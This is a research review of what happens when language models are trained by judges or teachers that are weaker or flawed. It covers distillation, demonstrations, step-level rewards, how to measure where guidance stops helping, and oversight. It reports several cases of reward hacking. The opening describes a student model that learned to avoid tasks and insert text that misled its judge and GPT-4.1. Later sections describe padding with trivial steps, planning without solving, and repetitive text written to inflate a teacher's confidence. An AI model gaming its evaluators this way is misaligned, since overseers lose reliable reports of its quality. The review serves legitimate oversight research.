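The Llama student in the last row of the table kept raising its score without becoming more helpful. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its answers and found that it had learned to avoid the task and add text that misled the judge. The same trick worked on the far larger reference evaluator, even after the researchers changed its instructions to warn against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular public benchmark, where the 8B student beat a much stronger baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

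Training with rewards from a 4-billion-parameter judge had taught the student to fool the 120-billion-parameter reference evaluator as well. The judge probably acquired some of the evaluator's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, so the student could exploit both at once. The reference score alone would have shown only steady improvement.

The story-writing results also depend on a reference evaluator. It learned from Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79% of pairs of human stories, but that figure doesn't cover the stories the students wrote late in training. It was also an answer-only model from the same family as the judges, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges in particular. A different Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of student and preferred the one from the answer-only judge's student in 42 of them, close to an even split. In one setting,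 94% of the stories that the answer-only judge's student wrote at its peak began with the same line. The reference evaluator rated those stories highly, though few readers would call such repetition good creative writing.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested their reference panel by taking away its rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the student trained by the strong judge on 86% of medical prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained student's answers on 78%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something in an answer, and only about 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

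By the panel's overall judgement, training with this reward was worse than no training. The damage was smaller with a better judge. On a seven-point scale, the overall quality of medical answers fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would not have removed the problem, because the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good. HealthBench, where the strong judge's student had seemed to improve throughout, also scores answers with a rubric. The panel may miss things too, since it also consists of models, although it agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other.

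### How far more preference data can take a student

A developer who cannot get a better judge may still be able to collect more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much this helps. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, which trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. These then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true reward followed

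peak gain = a + b × √(log M)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. This grows very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%, and doubling to 600,000 would add less than 3%.

The explanation treats training as a search for the best answer. Suppose the quality of a student's possible answers follows a normal distribution with spread σ. A dataset of *M* comparisons can say something about at most 2M answers, of which a share *p* is relevant to any given prompt. The best of 2pM random draws is typically about σ√(2 log 2pM) above average, and no way of using the data can do better on average than roughly that. Moving the student a limited distance from its starting point imposes a second limit. With a KL divergence of at most *K*,

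gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

So *K* should grow in step with log M. Slower growth wastes some of the data, and faster growth risks overoptimization. When a developer picks the best of *N* answers, *K* is roughly log N − 1, so *N* can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The formula also suggests why a stronger student may gain less from the same judge. If its answers vary less in quality, σ is smaller, and so is the maximum gain from any amount of comparison data. That would fit Gao's experiment, in which the larger student gained less, though Aouad and colleagues did not vary the student.

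The evidence for the exact form is limited. In the main experiment, log M fitted almost as well as its square root (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels and the smallest reward model. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed student without training it, so they do not test what happens when the student finds new ways to mislead the judge.

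Comparisons of the student's latest answers may help more than additional comparisons of its old ones. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that if a developer divided the same total distance *d* into *k* stages and trained a new reward model for each, the final gain would rise by β × *d* × log *k*. In the example with a peak of 1.8 at a distance of 4.5, four stages would add about 2.5. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first, which becomes less plausible when the judge providing the labels catches fewer and fewer of the student's mistakes.

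## Do demonstrations and step-by-step rewards hold stronger models back?

When a program can check a student's answers, developers don't need a fallible judge. But a right-or-wrong result gives the student little to learn from, so developers often add demonstrations to imitate or a score for each step. This guidance can help a student that rarely succeeds, but it might restrict one that already has a good approach.

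### Demonstrations written by another model

Fine-tuning on another model's answers can damage a student's reasoning, even when the other model is stronger and the answers are unrelated to the skill that suffers. In experiments from May 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' replies to ordinary chat requests, then gave each student 200 questions from each of four tests. The students mostly kept their scores on following instructions and answering multiple-choice questions, but some became much worse at competition mathematics, especially on harder problems.

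Weaker teachers tended to cause larger losses, but imitating a less capable teacher doesn't explain every loss. Qwen students also got worse after learning from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which were both stronger than they were. A line fitted to the results predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally good. The predicted loss reached zero only when the teacher scored about 13 percentage points higher. That figure is rough because the fit depended mostly on the Llama models, which were both bad at mathematics and harmful as teachers. Without them, the correlation between the skill gap and the loss was only 0.39.

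The probability the student assigned to the teacher's text was only weakly linked to how much that text harmed the student. Lists of three-digit numbers written by a teacher were even less probable than its chat replies, yet they did much less harm. This weakens another possible explanation, that improbable text pushes the student's parameters in erratic directions.

The researchers also considered whether fine-tuning damages the model at random. They trained each student on the teacher's answers in one mode and on its own answers in another, with the prompt indicating the mode. Mathematics performance fell only in the teacher's mode, whereas random damage should have lowered it in both.

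Their preferred explanation is that the student adopts the teacher's style of reasoning but reasons badly in it. Qwen models, for example, normally lay out mathematics with formatted headings and equations, but stopped doing so after training on a Llama model's chat replies. Further fine-tuning on a small number of the student's own earlier chat replies usually restored most of its performance. Starting its solutions with some text from the student's original version also helped.

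The researchers consider each piece of evidence weak on its own. In one test, student models learned to talk like pirates from pirate-style answers they had written themselves, with little harm to their math. An unusual voice is therefore not enough to cause the damage, but a pirate voice may not change how a model works through a problem. In some cases the students recovered only partly, and reinforcement learning did not consistently restore what they had lost.

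If this explanation is right, a change of style can lower a student's performance whether or not its teacher is better. The chat replies contained little that could improve the student's mathematics, so nothing offset the loss. Demonstrations of the task itself can raise performance by far more than the change of style lowers it. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 examples generated with its R1 model. This student solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% for a student that started from the same model and was trained only with reinforcement learning.

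### Demonstrations before reinforcement learning

Demonstrations can also prepare a student for reinforcement learning, which needs some successful attempts to reinforce. With eight attempts per problem, a student that succeeds 5% of the time fails all eight on 66% of problems. A student that succeeds half the time fails all eight on only 0.4%, so it needs demonstrations much less to get started.

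In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) tested this on four models that answer questions about images. They trained each model with reinforcement learning, either alone or after fine-tuning on about 50,000 examples with worked reasoning. The reinforcement learning methods were GRPO and DAPO. DAPO leaves out problems where the model's attempts are all right or all wrong. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

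| Student | Before training | DAPO alone | Demonstrations, then DAPO | Benefit with DAPO | Benefit with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 31.0% | 38.0% | +7.0 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 47.0% | 50.6% | +3.6 | +4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 49.7% | 51.3% | +1.6 | +3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 56.0% | 55.9% | −0.1 | +1.0 |

With DAPO, the benefit of demonstrations falls steadily to zero as the starting model gets stronger. With GRPO, it stays between 3 and 5 points for the first three models and then drops. Neither column shows clear harm, but the students with demonstrations had more training in total. At equal compute, the strongest student might have done better without them. That student was also one of the two models that wrote the demonstrations, so they probably contained less that was new to it.

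Weak students do not always benefit either. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025), fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on expert solutions made its performance collapse, while reinforcement learning alone improved it. The paper suggests that a weak model can struggle both to learn from expert solutions and to find its own.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a 24-billion-parameter model on general instructions reduced its later gains from reinforcement learning in mathematics. Ten steps of fine-tuning made little difference to the final average score, but more than 20 lowered it substantially. The experiment used only one size of model, so it can't show whether more capable models lose more.

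DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations on a much larger model, with 671 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added thousands of demonstrations at the start, then further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

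| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1% | 78.8% |

R1 did better on most tests, but R1-Zero led on the last two, so demonstrations could have done some harm. Because R1 also had the extra training, these differences do not show the effect of demonstrations alone.

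DeepSeek's early attempts to train models of 7 and 16 billion parameters without demonstrations failed. The models' answers grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. However, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did learn this way, scoring 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for its instruction-tuned counterpart. So the student's prior knowledge seems to matter as well as its size.

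### Human games and self-play in Go

The best-known case of a system surpassing others that learned from people comes from the board game Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained two neural networks of the same design. One learned to predict moves in human games. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. The human-trained network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours, though it remained worse at predicting professional players' moves.

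After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had learned from human games before improving through self-play.

In the first comparison, the network trained by self-play eventually learned more than the one trained on human games. But the second network had no self-play, so the comparison does not establish that starting with human games does lasting harm. The match against AlphaGo Master is a closer test of that, but Master also used hand-designed board features and had a different training run.

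The rules of Go also determine who won, so every game can be scored without error, and a program can generate as many games as its developers have the computing power to run. Most language tasks have neither advantage. AlphaGo Zero also started from nothing, whereas even R1-Zero had learned from an enormous amount of human writing before its reinforcement learning began.

Education researchers have found a similar reversal in people, called the *expertise reversal effect*. In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Worked Examples* (2001), Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues taught trade apprentices to write control programs for relay circuits. Novices learned more from studying worked examples than from solving problems, but this advantage disappeared and then reversed as they gained experience. The usual explanation is that experts waste limited working memory on reconciling the guidance with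 what they already know. This doesn't carry over to model training, because training barely changes a model that already gives a demonstration's tokens high probability. Demonstrations that differ from what the model would have done pose a greater risk than redundant ones.

### How step-level rewards assign credit

A student can learn from step-level rewards without copying anyone's solution. The rewards can come from a process reward model, which is trained on labels from people or automated checks (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Process Reward Models*). The training method must then convert the step scores into credit, which determines whether each step becomes more or less likely.

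The usual rule adds a step's own score to the scores of all later steps. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, propose using the worst score instead. Every step up to the worst one gets that score as its credit, and later steps get zero. In this invented example, the student plans well but makes a mistake in its second calculation:

| Step | Score | Credit by summing | Credit by the worst step |
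|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the solution | +1.0 | +1.5 | −0.6 |
| Choose a formula | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| First calculation (correct) | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Second calculation (wrong) | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Conclusion | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards encourages the planning and discourages the calculations, including the correct one. A student can then raise its reward by planning without solving the problem, as Cheng and colleagues observed. In their experiments with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, summing made training collapse almost immediately. With the worst-step rule, students performed as well as those trained on verified final answers, using about 30% as many training steps. Adding a small share of verified answers gave the best result.

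Averaging the scores creates a different loophole. A five-step solution with one wrong step scores 80%, but adding 15 trivial, correct steps raises the score to 95% without fixing the mistake. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports this kind of padding in students whose reward gave 40% of the weight to step correctness and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution.

A wrong solution can also earn high scores because each step looks reasonable. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a student asked for the maximum of an expression with four variables. The student assumed that all four were equal and got 0.75, while the correct answer is about 0.81. Its argument was well organised and scored 0.736 out of 1.

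To fix this, they subtract the average score of all wrong solutions to the same problem, which was 0.643 here. The wrong solution then gets a bonus of only 0.093 before weighting, and the average bonus across wrong solutions is zero. The step scores can still show which wrong attempt was better, which is most useful when every attempt fails.

### Do larger students gain less from step scores?

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. They scored steps by comparing the model's intermediate results with a reference solution rather than using a learned scorer. Rewarding steps gave 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for rewarding final answers. But on a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the chains of reasoning were logically valid when steps were rewarded, compared with 40% when final answers were.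 A mixture of the two rewards, with 90% of the weight on steps, gave 61.1% accuracy and raised the share of valid reasoning to 60%.

DeepSeek had less success with process reward models in large training runs, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists them among the company's unsuccessful attempts. Its developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Scoring steps with a learned model also led to reward hacking, and retraining that model took extra compute. The developers concluded that step scores were useful for choosing among finished answers, but that their benefit in training was small relative to the extra compute.

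DeepSeek's account is not evidence that step rewards hurt stronger students more. It includes no scores from matched training runs with and without them. DeepSeek also avoided using models trained to judge whole answers in reasoning tasks, because of reward hacking. The company cautions that its failures with step rewards do not mean the approach can't work.

Few studies vary the student's size while keeping the step reward fixed. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues did, using a 7-billion-parameter scorer that stayed unchanged during training. On average over six mathematics tests, their method beat the stronger answer-only baseline by 4.1 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter student but fell 0.5 points behind it for a 7-billion-parameter student. Most of that change comes from one competition test, on which the larger student scored 9 points below the baseline. Without that test, the method still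 helps both students, but the gain is smaller for the larger one, at 1.2 points compared with 3.5.

*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) found that rewarding individual tokens worked better than rewarding whole answers for students with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, though the two students came from different generations of Llama models. The earlier decline of the largest student in the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues involved a judge that rated whole stories, so it does not help settle whether step-by-step rewards hold stronger models back.

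*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares three sizes of student on a related kind of guidance. The students planned trips using search tools, and fixed rules checked the finished plans. One reward counted only complete success. A *dense* reward also gave partial credit for meeting some of the requirements, and a *staged* reward began with partial credit and later switched to complete success. The table shows the benefit of the dense and staged rewards over the success-only reward, in percentage points, on travel planning and on seven sets of factual questions not used in training.

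| Reward and test | 1.5B student | 3B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged, travel planning | +1.1 | +3.3 | −3.9 |
| Staged, factual questions | −4.9 | +3.4 | +2.4 |
| Dense, travel planning | −0.7 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| Dense, factual questions | +2.5 | 0.0 | −2.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit from a staged reward, while larger ones do better with a dense reward. On travel planning, the staged reward seems to help the smaller students and hurt the largest. But on factual questions, it hurt the smallest and helped the largest, and the effect of the dense reward also changed direction between the two tests. With 1,000 travel tasks, sampling alone gives each difference a standard error of up to about 2 points, so most of the travel differences are too small to support a recommendation based on model size.

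### Which cases are true reversals?

A true reversal occurs when the same guidance helps a weaker learner and hinders a stronger one. There is better evidence of this in people than in language models.

| Guidance | Classification | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples for trade apprentices | True reversal | The mechanism probably does not apply to model training |
| Human games in Go | Reversal in which source teaches more | Whether a start from human games does lasting harm |
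| Another model's chat replies | A cost even at equal skill, but not for every pair | Whether the cost grows with the student's capability |
| Demonstrations before reinforcement learning | Shrinking benefit, no clear reversal | Whether the benefit turns negative at equal compute |
| Step-level rewards | No clear evidence of a reversal | Too few comparisons across student sizes |

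## How can the crossover be detected?

Researchers still don't know whether demonstrations or step-level rewards ever hurt stronger models, mainly because few have trained students of several strengths with and without the same guidance. The experiment is simple in principle but needs more training runs and test questions than most studies have used.

### The controlled experiment

1. Choose at least four students of different strengths, ideally from one model family, and keep the teacher or judge fixed.
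2. Train each student with the signal and without it, on equal data and compute.
3. Retune the loss weight for each student, using questions that are not in the final test. Tune the runs without the signal equally carefully.
4. Repeat every run with several random seeds.
5. Test all the students at the end of training. Plot the benefit of the signal against the student's strength, with a confidence interval for each point.
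6. Find where the line between neighbouring points crosses zero, and calculate a confidence interval for that crossing too.

In an invented example, four students score 40, 55, 70 and 80 without the signal, and the signal changes their scores by +8, +4, +1 and −3 points. The line of score change against unaided score crosses zero at 72.5. If each change has a standard error of 1 point, the 95% interval for the crossover runs from about 67 to 76.

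Measuring a student's strength by its score without the signal can create a false trend. If that score is high by luck, the student will look both stronger and less helped by the signal than it really is. If these chance differences are large enough, the benefit will appear to shrink as strength increases, even if the true benefit is constant. Using separate runs to measure strength avoids this, as does plotting the benefit against the number of parameters.

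Research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, shows why steps 3 and 5 matter. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that unequal tuning had exaggerated the advantage of new optimizers, and that the ranking of two optimizers could reverse before training ended. After careful tuning, one group of optimizers sped up training 1.4-fold for models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1-fold for models with 1.2 billion.

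### How an untuned weight creates a false crossover

A loss weight tuned on a weak student can produce a false crossover when a developer reuses it for a strong one. In the averaging model, with a teacher whose squared error is 0.04, a student with an error of 0.09 does best at a weight of 0.69, which lowers its error to 0.028. The same weight doubles a strong student's error, from 0.010 to 0.020, but a weight of 0.2 would have lowered it to 0.008.

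The best weight also varies in real experiments. With Lu and Liu's largest teacher, benchmark accuracy was highest at a weight of 0.4 when the teacher had trained on 10 billion tokens, 1.0 at 100 billion and 0.8 at 300 billion. Borrowing a setting from a model of similar size is risky. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a study of one preference-training method, found that tuned settings transferred unreliably between model sizes. A short run on the target model could be a better guide.

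If tuning can set the weight to zero, the benefit never turns negative. The crossover is then the point at which the best weight reaches zero, so the developer should plot the best weight as well as the benefit. Tuning also tends to select weights that scored well by luck. If six weights are equally good and each score has a random error of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.3 points too high on average, so the final test needs fresh questions.

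### How many test questions and training runs?

Suppose a student's true accuracy is 70% without the signal and 68% with it. A test with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting this difference. At the 5% significance level, it also has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ 0.02²

Here *V* is the variance of the difference between the two students' scores on a single question, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. If the students answer different questions, *V* is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.68 × 0.32, or about 0.428, and each student needs about 8,400 questions.

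If both students answer the same questions, a developer can compare their results question by question. Because the students tend to find the same questions hard, this cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. V is then almost exactly the share of questions that only one of the two gets right. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for such comparisons, uses only these questions.

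| Comparison | Only one student is right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | – | 8,400 per student |
| Same questions, unrelated results | 43% | 8,400 |
| Same questions, typical overlap | 21% | 4,100 |
| Same questions, very similar students | 10% | 2,000 |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that V was close to p(1 − p) on many tests, where p is one model's accuracy. With this typical overlap, pairing roughly halves the number of questions needed. Students that started as copies of the same model may overlap more and need fewer questions.

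Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, and averaging several answers removes much of this noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which two models with partly similar strengths answer 198 questions. The smallest difference the test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten. Related questions provide less information than independent ones. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled once Miller accounted for this.

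Adding test questions shows more precisely whether two particular students differ, but it cannot make up for too few training runs, because another pair of runs might give a different result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the random seed between runs, which affected the order of the data and some of the starting parameters. The usual error bar covers only the choice of test questions, and scores varied between runs about twice as much as it would suggest.

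*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that a developer needs about 16 seeds with the signal and 16 without it to detect a 5-point difference, 44 of each for 3 points and 99 of each for 2 points. These numbers assume scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the formula would give about four seeds of each for a 2-point difference. Seed counts this small are unreliable, and *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) treats any result below five in a similar calculation as "at least five".

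To conclude that the signal's effect is negligible, a developer has to choose a margin, such as 1 point either way, and show that the effect lies within it, because failing to find a difference is not evidence of no effect. Showing that the effect is within 1 point takes about 17 runs with the signal and 17 without, if the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point and there is no true difference.

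### Cheaper signs during training

Even with five seeds, four students would need 40 final runs. Most developers will want signs of the crossover that they can get from one or two runs.

One such sign is *headroom*, the share of the teacher's score that the student has yet to reach:

headroom = 1 − (student's final score ÷ teacher's score)

A student that finishes at 22.29% with a teacher at 35.50% has a headroom of 37.2%. *DTDD* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to study *teacher takeover*, a variant of on-policy distillation. When the student's predictions differ too much from the teacher's, the teacher writes the rest of the answer or the next action, and the student also learns from what the teacher wrote.

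They compared takeover with ordinary on-policy distillation 23 times, and 19 of the comparisons followed a simple pattern. Takeover raised the average score in 12 comparisons with more than 10% headroom and lowered it in 7 with less. The four exceptions were:

- A student on household tasks gained 5.3 points on average during training despite a headroom of only 8.5%. It finished just 0.4 points ahead, so takeover mostly made it learn faster.
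- A programming student with 25% headroom lost 7.5 points when the teacher wrote about half of the training text. When the teacher wrote 2.8% of it, the same student gained 2.9 points. A developer who had tried only the larger amount might have mistaken this for a crossover.
- Two mathematics students with 29% and 42% headroom lost 0.1 and 0.4 points, which is too little to mean much.

Headroom is only a rough guide. He and colleagues chose the 10% boundary after seeing the results, and gains ranged from 0.1 to 4.4 points across six comparisons with the same headroom. One very weak student had 96% headroom but gained only 0.2 points because it could barely learn the task. Every comparison also included a teacher, so a loss at low headroom means that takeover did worse than ordinary distillation. It doesn't show that the student would have done better with no teacher.

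The teacher and student have to be scored on the same test. In one setting, He et al. used a teacher trained for online shopping, but it succeeded only 18.7% of the time in a rebuilt shop with a different catalogue. The student reached 21.2% with ordinary distillation and 11.6% with takeover.

An average score can also hide losses behind larger gains. For example, Zhong and colleagues found that early in distillation overshoot, the student was already losing successful choices that the teacher disfavoured. Sorting tasks by which model can solve them therefore helps. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation: Where Does the Teacher's Advantage Live?* (2026) did this for 200 problems, with four attempts by each model. Only the teacher could solve 77 of them, only the student could solve 4, both could solve 97 and neither could solve 22.

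The researchers then replaced some of the student's choices with the teacher's while the student was writing, without training it. On problems that only the teacher could solve, accuracy rose from 6.5% to 66.6%. On those that only the student could solve, it fell from 31.2% to 18.8%, though this was a drop from only 5 to 3 correct answers out of 16. There were 77 problems that only the teacher could solve and 4 that only the student could, so this student was probably far from a crossover. If these two counts approached each other during training, that would be a warning.

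A teacher can still be useful on problems it gets wrong. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), distillation from one kind of teacher worked even when the training set contained only problems the teacher had failed, while distillation from another kind did not help even on problems that teacher had solved. The teacher's success rate on each task therefore shows where the student could get worse, but not which tasks to leave out of training.

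*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) describes a more direct check. The teacher chooses one action, the student finishes the task, and the developer compares the expected reward with the student's expected reward when it acts alone. If the student succeeds in 60% of attempts on its own but in 40% after the teacher's choice, the teacher's advice is harmful at that step. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation: Roles, Pathologies, and Regulations* (2026) describes a check that needs less compute. It compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the student's answers. The teacher's signal is informative if it favours the right answers over the wrong ones.

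When the reward comes from a judge or a teacher, a developer can check whether the reward is rising while the score from the reference evaluator falls. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) added a reward for text that made the teacher more confident about the next token. At a weight of 1, the student solved 46.7% of problems in the 2024 AIME, compared with 45.8% without this reward. At a weight of 10, it solved only 37.1%, because it had learned to write repetitive text that raised the teacher's confidence without solving the problem. Regular checks with a reference evaluator can catch this, unless the student has learned to fool the evaluator too.

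### When the student's strength is not the cause

Some signals fail for reasons other than the student outgrowing its teacher. One is a capacity gap, where the teacher is too far ahead of the student. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, signals can also fail because the teacher and student reason in incompatible ways, or because a higher-scoring teacher has nothing new to teach.

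The length of the student's answers is an easily missed cause. In on-policy distillation, as the student's text gets longer, it may become less like anything the teacher would have written. Two papers from May 2026 describe how this weakens the teacher's guidance.

In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, a 1.5-billion-parameter student started solutions to competition mathematics problems, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finished them. The table gives the teacher's accuracy, estimated from curves that Liu and colleagues fitted to the results.

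| Tokens written by the student first | Original student | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 7,000 | 59% | 50% |
| 14,000 | 48% | 31% |

The teacher did not change, but it became less able to rescue the student's longer attempts, especially after distillation. This may have little effect on the student's final accuracy. When the maximum answer length in training rose from 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, the student's average on three years of AIME problems fell from 37.4% to 35.1%, which is a small difference for 90 problems.

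The second paper, *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), is better evidence that guidance that fades can lower a student's score while the teacher is still far ahead. It paired a teacher that averaged 62.2% on five mathematics tests with a student that started at 24.9%. The student reached 36.8% when the teacher supervised whole answers, and between 38.6% and 39.4% when the teacher supervised only the first 1,024 to 8,192 tokens.

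The best result, 40.1%, came from choosing a separate cut-off for each answer. At each token, the researchers measured how strongly the teacher preferred its first choice to its second among the student's four most likely options. They stopped supervision where this preference dropped and stayed low. Randomly swapping the cut-offs between answers gave 38.0%, so the benefit did not come just from using less supervision. The method also improved the scores of students with 4 and 8 billion parameters, by 2.3 and 2.1 points respectively.

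If a teacher's guidance gets worse later in an answer, and stronger students write longer answers, the result could look like a crossover. To check, a developer can repeat the comparison with the teacher supervising only the first few thousand tokens. If the harm disappears, the later text was probably the cause. Supervising only the first part is not always the right remedy, however. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that supervising whole answers worked better for the same number of training tokens when the student's answers were collected in advance instead of generated throughout training.

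### When nobody has the correct answers

These checks need correct answers, or at least an evaluator that the developer trusts. Li and Cai's example showed that more unlabelled data will not help where neither exists, so any test then needs another source of information.

| Source of information | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed outcomes | Whether the signal led to better results in practice | Problems early enough to prevent them, or harm that nobody notices |
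| Expert adjudication | Crossovers for supervisors less capable than the experts | Crossovers beyond the experts' own ability |
| Planted errors | How often a judge misses known kinds of mistake | How often it misses kinds nobody thought to plant |
| Easier tasks | Whether the benefit shrinks as tasks get harder | Whether that trend continues where nobody can check |

*Delayed outcomes* are the closest substitute for correct answers. A developer can wait to see whether a forecast was right or a repaired program still crashes. Students trained with and without the signal can forecast the same events, which allows a paired comparison. With decisions, the developer can usually carry out only one student's choice in each case, and has to assign cases at random because one student might otherwise get easier ones. This comparison is unpaired, so detecting a drop in success from 70% to 68% would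 again take about 8,400 cases per student. By the time the outcomes are known, the developer may already have replaced both students.

*Expert adjudication* can work sooner. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a design called *sandwiching*, based on an earlier proposal by Cotra. It uses a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and the experts judge the result only at the end. To look for a crossover, one could train students of increasing strength on the participants' labels, then have the experts compare each student with one trained without the labels.

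In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants who could consult an AI assistant scored about 10 points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. The design works only if participants are less capable than the model, so the researchers excluded one participant from each task who did much better unaided than the others and outperformed the model. On the exam questions, the excluded participant scored 84%, while the others averaged 57%.

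Experts need to judge only the questions on which the two students gave different answers, because a verdict on a shared answer can't change the difference between their scores. In the paired comparison with 4,100 questions, these are the roughly 860 that exactly one student got right, plus any on which the students gave different wrong answers. Ideally, the experts wouldn't know which student wrote which answer.

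*Planted errors* test the judge instead of the student. If a judge catches 90 of 100 planted mistakes, its true detection rate for mistakes of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. But the rate may be much lower for the mistakes a strong student makes, as Zhou and colleagues found with stronger solvers. So it is better to plant real mistakes that a model about as strong as the student made on problems with known answers. The test also needs correct answers, because a judge that rejects everything would catch every planted error. A falling detection rate is a warning that the crossover may be near, but it does not show that training with the judge has become worse than training without it.

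On *easier tasks*, where answers exist, a developer can measure the benefit of supervision and extend the trend to harder tasks. Suppose the benefit is +6, +4 and +2 points at difficulty levels one, two and three. A straight line through these points predicts a benefit of −2 at level five. If each measurement has a standard error of 1 point, the 95% interval for that prediction runs from −6.3 to +2.3, even if the trend is linear. The trend may not be linear, and the levels that people consider hard may not be the ones models find hard. The method can also fail when the type of task changes, as the trust functions did when they moved from multiple-choice questions to chess.

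A developer can test the extrapolation by setting aside the hardest difficulty level that still has known answers, predicting the benefit there from the easier levels, and measuring it. There is little reason to trust the next prediction if this one is wrong, but it is more credible if this one is right and the harder tasks are hard for the same reasons.

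## What follows for overseeing systems near their supervisors' competence?

A student about as capable as its supervisor may still need supervision, depending on what the supervision is for. Supervision can teach a skill, state what people want, or check what the student has done. Most of the experiments on distillation, weak labels and demonstrations concern teaching. A supervisor who knows less mathematics than the student can teach it little more mathematics.

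A student does not learn what people want just by becoming more skilled. A chess program can find a strong move in almost any position without knowing whether the child it is playing would like a hard game or an easy one. A language model can often guess such preferences from the human writing it has learned from. But if it guesses wrong, the child's answer is the one that counts, however capable the model is.

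Checking a student model's work gets harder as the model improves, because its remaining mistakes are less obvious. If human labels no longer raise the model's test scores, the developer has learned only that people have little left to teach it on that test. The developer still needs people to say what they want and to check the model's work.

### When a correction contains both a mistake and a preference

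A single correction can combine these functions. Suppose a model plans a business trip and books a flight. The traveller changes the booking to a train and adds that the train is faster. In fact the flight is two hours faster, and the model is more accurate about timetables than the traveller.

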